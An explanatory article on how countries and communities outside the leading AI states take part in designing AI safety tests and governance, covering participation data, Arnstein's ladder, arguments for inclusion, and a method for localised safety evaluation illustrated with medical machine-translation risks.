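# Regional and Global South participation in designing AI safety and governance

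## Who designs AI safety measures, and who is absent

Regional and Global South participation in AI safety and governance means people and institutions outside the leading AI countries helping to design the tests, laws and agreements that apply to AI systems. It can range from commenting on a draft to deciding what goes into it. Participation is an issue because far more countries use AI than design or test it. People in nearly 150 countries use the technology, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), while the United States and China control most of the infrastructure behind it. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts adoption at over half the population in some countries but below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

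### Safety, governance and the institutes

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through accidents, misuse or systems that act against human intentions. AI governance is broader and includes the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. Amrita Sengupta's *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (2026) treats technical standards as the link between principle and practice, since they turn a word like "transparency" into something an auditor can check.

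People disagree about which harms belong under "safety". One camp, as Sengupta describes it, concentrates on unlikely but catastrophic outcomes from very capable systems, such as a loss of human control. Many civil society organisations and Global South governments start instead with harms that are already visible, such as discrimination, misinformation, precarious work and lost privacy. The definition affects who is counted as taking part, because a list of bodies that test for catastrophic risk will leave out a regulator that works on biased welfare software.

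Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023, around the time of its AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States followed the same month. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had institutes by the end of 2024, and India announced one in January 2025. Most of them test and advise but cannot compel companies to act. The European Union's AI Office, usually listed with them, is the exception because it can enforce the EU AI Act. Some institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

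Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link these bodies, and the resulting network dates its founding to that November. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became coordinator. The UK government announced the changes in a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

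*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, lists ten members of the network when it met in Seoul in 2026: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America. China and India are not members, although India has an institute. Kenya is a member despite not appearing in Sengupta's table of ten leading institutes.

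The network produces shared methods, not laws. In 2026 it finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and bring out a model's full capabilities. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper alongside the guidance on an open question in testing. Membership therefore matters mostly because it affects who writes the methods that other evaluators may copy.

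### A label for very different countries

"Global South" is a loose political term for lower- and middle-income countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. "Global Majority" covers much the same group. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, use it for countries in those regions that have experienced social and economic marginalisation and whose communities have been racialised as ethnic minorities. China does not fit neatly under either term. Its government counts the country as part of the Global South, but Okolo and Raji call it the notable exception to Western dominance in computing power, data and expertise.

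Some of the people whom the term "Global South" is meant to describe object to it. In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, written for the Paraguayan civil society group TEDIC, Maricarmen Sequera Buzarquis reports on discussions around the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. She writes that speakers constantly invoked the Global South, but that the term emerged as "a position rather than a place", a category that outsiders apply to a very mixed set of countries. On that reading, the term describes a country's relationship to those who make the technology and the rules, and has little to do with geography.

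Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang, two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, define the Global South in a similar way, by its distance from the centre of the AI supply chain and of rule-making. To show how much its members differ, *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, July 2026) sorts countries on two dimensions. The first is capability, which they assess from infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions. The second is orientation, meaning what a government wants from AI policy, which they infer from national strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships. Combining the two gives four main types of country.

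| Type | Capability | Examples | Usual approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | India, Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia; South Africa on some issues | Build domestic computing capacity and propose rules of their own |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia; ASEAN as a group | Use non-binding regional guidance to keep room between rival outside rules |
| Development-first | Low to medium | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal and most other African Union members | Treat AI policy as part of policy on health, farming and education |
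| External-embedding | Weak | Pacific island states, Caribbean nations, some smaller Latin American economies | Adopt templates from the EU, UNESCO or a regional organisation |

Cai and Guan's scale stops at "medium-high" because they judged that virtually no Southern country comes near the United States or China across chips, models, capital and standard-setting together. They leave China out of the table and treat it, like the United States and the EU, as a source of rules that other countries must adapt to. They describe Chinese initiatives in friendly terms, which a reader may want to discount, but their classification of other countries does not depend on those descriptions. The classification is weaker on orientation, which takes a good deal of judgement. They concede that South Africa, Brazil and Indonesia can change type with the issue, and that Singapore, a rich country, is included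 because of its role inside ASEAN.

Even so, Global South countries clearly differ widely. Cai and Guan use World Bank figures showing that more than 95% of people in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia are online, compared with roughly 41% in Nigeria, 35% in Kenya and 32% in Rwanda. An official in Abu Dhabi deciding how to regulate a national computing cluster has little in common, as a participant, with an official in Fiji deciding which foreign template to adopt, though both would count as "Global South" at a summit.

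Weaker countries can pool their resources through regional organisations. The African Union, with 55 members, published a continental AI strategy in July 2024. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, issued a voluntary guide on AI governance and ethics the same year. CARICOM in the Caribbean and the Pacific Islands Forum represent smaller states with fewer staff. Cai and Guan argue that acting together takes money and officials' time, and that the countries that most need to do it are the least able to spare either.

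### Counting who is absent

The most widely quoted figures on participation come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Seven countries had joined all seven of the international AI initiatives this expert group examined, and 118 had joined none.

The sample covered seven initiatives from 2019 to 2024: the OECD and G20 principles on AI, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the relevant text, and belonging to the EU or the African Union was not enough by itself. Of the 118 countries that were party to none of the initiatives, 48 were among Africa's 54 states, 44 were among the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 were among the 33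 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one was in Eastern Europe. Every state in the UN's Western group had joined at least one.

The seven countries that joined all seven texts are the G7 members: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. No other country could have joined all seven, because one of the texts was a statement by G7 ministers. The count of 118 countries that joined none is more informative, because those countries make up 61% of the UN's 193 members and some of them have an AI sector. In slides on the same count, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI noted that nine of the 118 ranked among the top 60 AI nations.

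The figure of 118 also depends on the experts' decision to exclude regional agreements and the UN's own instruments, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 states adopted. If they had included that recommendation, almost no country would have scored zero. The figure therefore measures absence from the limited-membership groups and invitation-only summits where richer countries did much of their early work on AI. It also gives every state equal weight, so Tuvalu counts as much as Nigeria. G20 membership alone keeps India, Brazil and China out of the 118.

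The count is also more than two years old. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and Sengupta records that 92 countries and international organisations backed the declaration from the 2026 New Delhi summit. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a China-sponsored body based in Shanghai. According to The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, the signatories include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa but no major Western democracy. The figure of 118 is therefore probably too high today, though how much too high depends on which of the newer forums are counted.

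AI governance documents also come mostly from a few places. Sengupta cites research on more than 470 of them, nearly two-thirds of which came from Europe, the United States and China. Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean contributed very few.

### Computing power and researchers

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and testing one thoroughly also takes a fair number. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026 and China 10%, which leaves 18% for everyone else. These figures appear in a TIME essay by Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University, which Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) summarises. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance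 of existing chip clusters and China 15%. All these figures are estimates. No public register records where the chips end up, so Epoch AI uses customs and production data for its database of chip imports, described in its *Geopolitics of AI*.

Only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI development, and more than 150 have none, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Africa and South America have almost no such data centres.

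Data centre counts are a poorer guide, partly because sources disagree. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 5,427 in the United States, while Cai and Guan, using a commercial directory, give 4,438, along with 369 in China and about 260 in all of Africa. A count also gives a small server hall the same weight as a campus that trains frontier models.

A country can host computing power that a foreign company controls. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Microsoft has expanded its cloud regions in South Africa, Kenya and Indonesia. A count by location credits that capacity to the host countries, even though Microsoft decides who may use it and at what price.

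The latest figure on researchers comes from a Carnegie Endowment study, which Vashistha also cites, of more than 10,000 people who published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three-quarters of them worked for employers in the United States or China. The study classed people by employer, so a Nigerian scientist at a Californian company counts as American. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent goes abroad, so the three-quarters figure reflects where institutions are strong more than where researchers come from. NeurIPS also covers all of machine learning, and the geography of safety research could be different.

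The World Bank's advice to developing countries takes this concentration as given. According to Financial Express' *AI leadership remains concentrated in THESE countries, says World Bank*, the Bank recommends that they adapt existing models to local languages, laws and businesses rather than build frontier systems. A government that follows this advice will mostly regulate software made in other countries.

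### Attendance and influence

None of these counts measures influence. The UN experts recorded which governments endorsed a text, but a government can endorse a text it had little part in writing. Kenya's membership in the institutes' network also doesn't show how much influence it has. Sengupta calls it significant symbolic progress, but says that gaps in capacity persist and that shared tests may still reflect Kenyan languages and conditions poorly.

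Counts of participating states also don't show whether people outside government took part. Sequera Buzarquis writes that the organisers of the 2025 Paris summit and the 2026 New Delhi summit kept civil society groups out of the negotiations. Her evidence is partial because it comes from her own organisation's experience.

The international lists can also understate a country's involvement, since a country missing from them may be developing AI policy at home. Okolo and Raji found that by July 2025, 13 African countries, including Benin, Lesotho and Zambia, had national AI strategies or draft policies.

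Which bodies a country takes part in matters as much as whether it takes part at all. Cai and Guan argue that Global South governments have their strongest voice in bodies like the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, and their weakest in technical standards committees and export-control talks, where decisions directly affect what a country can buy or sell. Sengupta similarly reports that participants in the main international committee on AI standards still come disproportionately from high-income countries and large technology companies, although women lead half of the delegations at its plenary meetings.

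## Deciding what participation is for

Before choosing whom to invite, the organiser of a safety test or the drafter of a rule has to decide which decision participants may change, and how far. A Kenyan linguist might be allowed to correct the translation of a test question, or to decide which questions belong in the test. Both are forms of participation, but the second gives the linguist far more power.

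### From informing to veto

The usual vocabulary for these differences comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power each gave citizens.

The two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder are manipulation and therapy, which she calls non-participation because officials use them to win people's support or to "cure" them. Above these are informing, consultation and placation. People at these levels can hear and speak, and under placation a few sit on boards, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens first gain real power at partnership, where they and officials share decisions under rules that neither can change alone. Under delegated power, citizens hold most of the seats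 or a veto, and under citizen control, the top rung, they run the programme.

Four of these degrees matter most for AI:

- **Informing.** Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which AI companies set out which dangerous capabilities will trigger extra safeguards. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, describe them as products of internal design, without community consultation. A regulator in Accra can read the thresholds but had no part in setting them.
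- **Consulting.** Diplomats drafting a UN text on AI may invite written submissions. As Tech Policy Press' *Global Goals, Local Realities* points out, nothing obliges them to reflect those submissions in the text.
- **Sharing the decision.** The network of AI safety institutes comes close, since its members, Kenya among them, produce common guidance on testing. It would be a partnership in Arnstein's sense only if the larger members could not overrule Kenya.
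- **Veto.** The Indigenous data sovereignty movement, which Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, describes, claims a right for Indigenous peoples to control data from and about their communities. Where a developer respected that right, a community could keep recordings of its language out of a training set.

One programme can mix several degrees of participation. In Philadelphia, residents objected when the city showed them a finished application of more than 400 pages and asked them to endorse it. The residents rewrote the section on participation and won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee. They also won more than $20,000 a month to pay for their own organisers and planners, and the right to hold back any plan until the city had settled its differences with them. Under federal law, the city council still made the final decision. Arnstein counted only about 15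 of the first 75 Model Cities where residents shared significant power, and in all but one of those they got it by demanding it.

She acknowledged that neither officials nor citizens form a single bloc, that a real programme might have 150 rungs, and that the ladder leaves out obstacles such as a community group's lack of money or expertise. Another drawback for AI is that the ladder suggests participants should have as much power as possible. A Yoruba speaker who checks a translation, for example, has no obvious claim to veto a treaty. How much power participants should have depends on why the organiser wants them, and advocates give four main reasons for participation.

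### Local knowledge

One reason for participation is that participants supply information. The harm an AI system does depends partly on local facts, and people who live or work in a place know some that distant designers don't. Designers who leave those people out will miss some risks and write some rules that nobody can carry out.

Many cases support the claim that local facts matter. Png notes that a model trained on North American traffic or public health data cannot simply be moved to Central America or Africa. She also cites South Africa's Smart ID, which reminds some citizens of the population register that the apartheid government used to segregate them. The African Union's AI strategy has separate categories for environmental risks and for risks to African values, and Okolo and Raji link the environmental category to Africa's experience of mining pollution and oil spills.

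*Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, gives another example, the Kenyan mobile money service M-PESA. Young members of the advocacy group Encode in countries including India, Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya wrote the report before the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. M-PESA lifted 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2% of Kenyan households, but it also exposed users to new kinds of fraud and to opaque prices. Regulators who dealt with those problems learned things that would help anyone writing rules for automated finance.

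Whether participation brings such knowledge into a design depends on how organisers run it. In Denver, consultation was enough. Model Cities planners assumed that residents overcharged by local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Elsewhere, surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds, but Arnstein observes that most of them answered without knowing what else they could have, such as free health insurance. Likewise, a nurse in Kano can report that a chatbot gives bad advice in Hausa, but she is unlikely to ask for a test of a capability she has never heard of.

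Nationality is also a poor guide to who holds the knowledge. A former staff member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, writing in Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, recalls senior officials from developing countries who governed technical fields in which their countries had little scientific capacity. Local knowledge is a stronger reason to include nurses, translators and local regulators than diplomats. Advocates sometimes also cite a theorem about diverse groups, but it is more relevant to choosing a team. Local knowledge justifies consulting people, provided that organisers do so before the design is fixed and explain the options, but it doesn't give anyone a right to decide.

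### A say for people under a rule

Another argument for participation is that people who must live under a rule are entitled to a say in making it, even if they know nothing that its designers don't. This applies to AI because a few governments and companies write rules that people elsewhere must live under. The essay *New Global Governance Window* makes this argument using the economist Amartya Sen's view of development as the expansion of people's freedom. On that view, excluding people from making the rules that shape their opportunities is itself an "unfreedom".

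The EU's AI Act has no legal force over a Ghanaian firm that sells only in Ghana, but it has indirect influence through the "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments outside Europe adopt European standards. Okolo and Raji report that critics worry these standards don't suit the economies or enforcement capacity of many countries that adopt them. Still, a government that copies a law is choosing to do so, even if trade leaves it few alternatives.

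Companies' decisions are more directly binding. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) observes that a few private firms decide much of what gets built, how quickly, with what safeguards and when it is released. Third World Network cites an analysis by the think tank RAND in which American services drew about 93% of visits to the major chatbot sites in August 2025, and Chinese services about 6%. Most chatbot users outside the United States therefore use chatbots on terms that American companies wrote.

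The entitlement needs a limit, however. If it covered everyone a decision affects, nearly the whole world would have a claim on every large AI decision. An entitlement limited to people who must obey a rule or accept its terms supports giving them more than consultation, because drafters can ignore what they submit. They would need a share in the decision, through representatives they can remove.

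Governments may not speak for their people, even though they are the obvious representatives. Png gives the example of Kenya's national digital identity system. The Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took the government to court, arguing that the system violated constitutional rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination. In an international negotiation on digital identity, the Kenyan government's delegation would have defended the system that these groups were challenging.

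Including civil society groups is the usual remedy when governments are unrepresentative. *Pathways to inclusion*, a policy brief on the Global Majority, argues that organisations rooted in communities can bring in the views of those whom AI affects most. But nobody elects those organisations either. A US government study that Arnstein summarises found that residents active in the Model Cities programme mostly came from the upwardly mobile working class, and were unlikely to reflect the views of the unemployed or the young. Excluding a government because it is unrepresentative also leaves its citizens with no representative at all. Including both governments and civil society groups at least makes their disagreements visible.

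### Wide adherence

The argument for participation that appeals most to powerful states is that it serves their own interest. Some AI risks cross borders, so a rule against them fails if important states ignore it. States are more likely to keep rules they helped to write, so the states whose compliance matters should help to write them.

Podar and colleagues support the claim about borders with cases from other industries. Melamine in Chinese milk powder harmed more than 300,000 children in 2008, and 24 countries imposed bans. Rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones with weaker laws until governments agreed on the Basel Convention. AI companies could similarly move risky work to countries with the loosest rules.

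In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) of the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, list several ways this might happen with advanced AI. Developers could train a dangerous model in data centres in India or Singapore, for instance, or adapt an openly released model there. They could also hire workers in such countries to rate a model's answers during training. The paper's claim applies to some Global South countries and does not imply that every state is equally important.

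The claim that taking part makes states comply has less support. Podar and colleagues cite the UN's 2018 migration compact, which several states abandoned. But the United States and the European governments that withdrew had been free to negotiate it, so the case shows that an invitation doesn't guarantee adherence. Commitment to AI safety texts is limited anyway. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) cites an index of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five of the main international declarations and initiatives.

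Wide agreement can also weaken a rule. India and other developing countries pressed for differentiated duties in the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Under the final text, developed countries should lead with economy-wide emission cuts, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards them. This is proof of Southern influence, as Abungu and colleagues argue, but it also made the rule weaker. One way to limit such weakening is to let countries reach the same result by different means. Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) concludes from 327 policy documents of the African Union, ASEAN, APEC and the G20 that a voluntary ASEAN standard and a binding EU law can have equivalent effects on algorithmic bias.

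Critics of inclusion reply that few states host frontier developers, and a small group of those states could act faster than a large assembly. This argument is strong for limits on the largest training runs, since the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing capacity. It is weaker for rules on adapting released models, because adaptation takes far less computing power and can happen in many more places. The small group could therefore act first on training while a wider group works on release and adaptation.

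Rules that a club agrees on quickly can still be unfair to outsiders. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), states without frontier models must either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose supplier states can restrict the service or withhold the best capabilities, or fall behind. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, Adan considers the arguments for and against inclusion and judges that rich countries undervalue the arguments for it.

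On its own, the argument from adherence supports giving a share in the decision to states that could undermine a rule, such as India, Singapore and Brazil, but it offers little support for giving one to Tuvalu. *New Global Governance Window* accepts a similar limit when it calls for the right mix of participants rather than for including everyone.

### Harm

People can also bear the burdens of AI without being subject to any AI rule or able to undermine one. Png describes low-paid workers who label training data, communities near the mines that supply minerals for hardware, and populations on whom companies test unfinished products. Cambridge Analytica, for example, used its election tools in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Western democracies. If bearing the burdens of an activity entitles people to a voice in decisions about it, these groups are entitled to one. Png uses the disability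 rights slogan "nothing about us without us", as do Podar and colleagues.

But people who are harmed can be owed something other than a voice in decisions. An employer who withholds a data labeller's pay owes the worker wages, and a seat on an advisory panel does not replace them. The argument that harm entitles people to a voice needs a further premise, that decision-makers will neglect people who have no power over them. Png supplies it, arguing that the officials and executives who make the decisions, mostly in Europe and North America, have little experience of how the harms work.

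This argument supports participation by affected groups rather than by countries, since a software executive in Bangalore doesn't share a miner's risks. It also justifies a veto in some cases, because a community can reasonably refuse to be the test site for an unfinished system. That veto shouldn't extend to general safety standards, because any one group could then block a protection that others need.

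Published research gives little support to some safety researchers' worry that an agenda covering labour, mining and discrimination will crowd out rarer but more severe risks, such as AI help with biological weapons. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Part of that gap follows from the classification, because a paper mainly about discrimination counted as an ethics paper by definition, but the growth of safety research is harder to explain that way.

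Summits have come to give less attention to severe risks, though not mainly because of Southern concerns. Chesterman recounts that the 2025 meeting in Paris replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action", and that many attendees found it closer to a trade show. India changed the agenda again in 2026. Time at any single summit is limited, so it is reasonable to worry that Southern concerns will crowd out severe risks there, and separate sessions would partly address this. Southern participants also don't all want the same agenda. Abungu and colleagues, for example, write about global catastrophe.

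### Voice and access

Joint testing raises a separate worry. Evaluators need access to models, and wider access may spread capabilities that help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024), in *Voice and Access in AI*, call this the dual-use dilemma and treat it as a reason why leading AI states restrict access. The paper is about what it calls the Global AI Majority, roughly the Global Majority plus parts of Eastern Europe. It proposes three approaches:

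- **Interest alignment** means looking for arrangements that benefit both the leading AI states and the countries seeking a larger role. It answers the small-club objection by giving the club a reason to open up.
- **Participatory architecture** means building participation into the institutions that govern AI, so that it doesn't depend on an invitation from each host. The authors want stronger regional bodies for the same reason.
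- **Safety assurance** covers mechanisms that let access widen while managing the security risk. The options they assess run from building models at home to structured access, in which outsiders use a deployed model under set conditions.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a later Oxford proposal, similarly combines technology transfer with non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

The proliferation objection applies much more strongly to access than to voice. A Brazilian delegate doesn't need to see a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, to vote on how much help with biology it may give. A delegate without access can't test the model, though, and has to trust the developer's account of it. Safety assurance could reduce this problem, but if the leading AI states alone decide what counts as safe, they keep a veto over everyone else's access.

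The publications in favour of inclusion are less independent of each other than their number suggests, because some share authors. Sumaya Adan co-wrote the paper on bystanders and wrote the post on including the Global South, and Cecil Abungu and Chinasa Okolo both co-wrote *Voice and Access in AI*.

### The paradox of participation

People can participate without influencing decisions. Png borrows the phrase "paradox of participation" from earlier writers to describe inclusion that exists alongside continuing structural harm. Organisers bring in people from the Global South, perhaps in fair proportion, but the same institutions still control the money, the agenda and the decisions. Png regards inclusion as only a first step and argues for co-governance, in which Southern governments and civil society help define their own roles. Arnstein saw the same danger earlier in American cities, where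 participation without power let officials claim they had considered every side.

Recent AI summits fit the description. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* finds that civil society had only a limited role in shaping agendas and outcomes. The Paris summit had a steering committee and working groups open to outsiders, but their impact varied and access to the main summit was restricted. Sequera Buzarquis reports that the MAP-AI initiative, whose meetings drew more than 500 participants, also judged civil society's role in the summits largely symbolic. Both assessments come from organisations that want a larger role, though their demands are specific. CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for Global South role in AI governance dialogue* reports a March 2026 statement in which Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group, asked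 the UN's Global Dialogue for a role in setting priorities and the resources to participate.

Efforts to include absent governments can still leave them without influence. Podar and colleagues suggest that Southern governments missed the early summits because hosts didn't invite them, they lacked staff and money, or the agenda ignored their concerns. They propose a consultation after each summit, in which absent governments comment on the resolutions and suggest items for the next one. Those comments would come too late to change the resolutions. Suggesting agenda items would be more useful if the next host had to take them up.

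A seat with little money behind it can still be useful. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, won consensus decision-making at the UN's trade and development conference, which Abungu and colleagues count as a redesign of the institution. *New Global Governance Window* assesses the group's record less favorably, noting that it has demanded an equal voice since the 1960s without much change in how the UN distributes power. Png cites research that found little evidence that participation brings lasting material benefit to the most vulnerable people. Field experiments can test more directly whether it does.

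An organiser can check for the paradox in advance by asking whether participants control any of the budget and whether they can put an item on the agenda. In Philadelphia, residents had a budget of their own and could propose plans. Most guests at an AI summit have neither power. How much of each power participants need depends on the purpose, but just informing them is not enough for any of the four purposes.

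| Purpose | Participants | Degree of power |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying facts that designers lack | People with first-hand knowledge, such as nurses, translators and local regulators | Consultation before the design is fixed |
| Giving people a say over rules they live under | Representatives they can remove, with civil society groups alongside | Shared decision |
| Getting a rule widely followed | States that could undermine it | Shared decision on obligations |
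| Protecting people who bear the harm | The affected groups themselves, such as data workers or communities near mines | Veto over specific uses of their data or trials on them; a voice in general rules |

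## Finding the local conditions that change a risk

Local people can improve a safety test only if its designers know what to ask them. A risk described only as "a medical chatbot gives wrong advice" is too vague to guide the questions, because the harm depends on what happens next. The wrong advice may have no effect in a hospital where a pharmacist checks each prescription, but it may kill someone in a clinic without a pharmacist.

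In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) offer a method for working out how a risk would arise in a particular place. Most of them work at the ILINA Program or the University of Cape Town. They focus on severe risks from frontier AI in Africa but expect similar problems wherever test designers have overlooked local conditions. Their method can be summarized in four steps.

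### From a general risk to a local one

The designers first describe who uses the system, in which language and for which decisions. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) recommends testing the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. "A language model that answers medical questions" would describe both those clinics and a Boston hospital, so a useful description would add whether a nurse or a doctor reads the answer, which language the patient speaks and what happens when the connection drops.

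Next, the designers list what the deployment depends on. Ireri and colleagues report that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization (WHO) considers 4.45 necessary for universal health coverage. A rule that a clinician must review every AI recommendation gives little protection where one nurse sees every patient. The list should also include services that depend on each other, since a power cut can stop the water pumps and the phone network as well as the clinic's computer.

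In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and saved thousands of patients from preventable blindness. The United Nations panel notes that an existing care network provided the follow-up treatment. Testing how accurately the software reads eye images wouldn't show whether a district without such a network would benefit.

The third step is to trace how a failure becomes a harm. Ireri and colleagues divide this process into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets the danger through) and exposure (where people and systems meet it). They illustrate it with the WHO's malaria eradication programme of the 1950s and 1960s, which used much the same strategy everywhere. The hazard was the same across regions, but much of Africa had weak public health systems and large areas affected by malaria. The programme succeeded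 in many regions but failed in Africa, where controlling the disease might have worked better than trying to eliminate it.

Finally, the designers ask which existing check would catch the failure in time. Ireri and colleagues include this question in their discussion of weak oversight, but it should be a separate step because a formal check may not work in practice. For instance, a doctor who can't read Chinese can't proofread discharge instructions in Chinese. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023) describes a randomised experiment on this problem, in which three bilingual physicians rated the translations for accuracy and clinical risk. Automatic quality scores helped doctors judge when to rely on a translation, and translating the text back into English helped them spot critical errors. But back-translation needs software that works well in both directions,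 so it may fail in the languages where doctors need it most.

### Mistranslation in medicine

Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. The United Nations panel reports that machine translation into the language has turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A patient who reads that a drip contained insecticide may well refuse the next one, and a nurse who can't read Tigrinya won't know why.

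The panel took these examples from Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*. They tested one publicly available translation system on Amharic and Tigrinya, using text from existing medical datasets. Errors were most common where the original sentence contained medical terms, descriptions of procedures, synonyms or figurative language, or where the two languages order words differently. They also tried rewording the original sentence and translating it through a related language, but neither reduced the clinical risk when the underlying model was poor. The examples show that dangerous errors occur, but not how often or whether any has hurt a patient.

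Research on Asian languages has found a similar pattern. *Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems* compared AI models on four clinical tasks, including diagnosing glaucoma and writing radiology reports, in English, Chinese, Malay, Thai and Persian. The models performed worse in the languages with little digital text than in those with plenty.

A region such as Latin America and the Caribbean is too large a unit for this kind of analysis. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* summarises a Stanford paper from February 2026, which found that models like GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, handled medical translation very well in Spanish but struggled with Haitian Creole. The same software would therefore be riskier in a clinic in Port-au-Prince than in one in Bogotá.

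Advice can also be wrong for a place even when it is translated perfectly. The WHO has warned that a model summarising treatment options for a health ministry in a low-income country might recommend an approach that suits only rich countries, according to AuntMinnie's *WHO: AI use in low-income countries could be 'dangerous'*. A translator would not catch that error, so someone who knows which drugs and equipment local clinics have would need to check the summary.

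### An invented example

Suppose two clinics use the same AI translation tool for 200 consultations a day. Clinic A works in a language the model handles well, and a bilingual nurse reads the output. Clinic B works in a language with little digital text and has no bilingual nurse.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations a day | 200 | 200 |
| Consultations with an error | 2%, or 4 a day | 8%, or 16 a day |
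| Share of errors that nobody catches | 10% | 60% |
| Uncaught errors a day | 0.4 | 9.6 |

Clinic B has 24 times as many uncaught errors as Clinic A, because the model makes four times as many mistakes in the second language and each mistake is six times as likely to go uncaught by staff. In Ireri and colleagues' terms, the model's errors are the hazard, the missing nurse is the vulnerability and the 200 consultations are the exposure. An evaluator who measured only the model's error rate would conclude that Clinic B was four times as risky as Clinic A, and would miss the sixfold difference that comes from the setting.

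Separating the two factors also helps a health ministry decide what to fix. If developers cut the model's error rate in Clinic B to 2%, 2.4 errors a day would still get through. If the clinic instead caught errors as well as Clinic A does, only 1.6 would get through, even without a better model. With these numbers, hiring a bilingual nurse would help more than retraining the model, though other numbers could reverse the order. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful and easy to catch, but a fluent sentence with the wrong dose is harder to notice than a garbled one.

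### When a local harm counts as severe

Ireri and colleagues wouldn't class Clinic B's errors as a severe risk. They reserve that term for harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or hundreds within weeks, or that costs a country at least 5% of its GDP. The harm must also be sudden, and frontier AI must be necessary for it to reach that scale, a condition they call amplification. They would treat 1,000 deaths spread over a decade as a social effect of AI, which calls for other methods. But errors like Clinic B's could become sudden if thousands of clinics used the same model and an update introduced the same fault in all of them at once.

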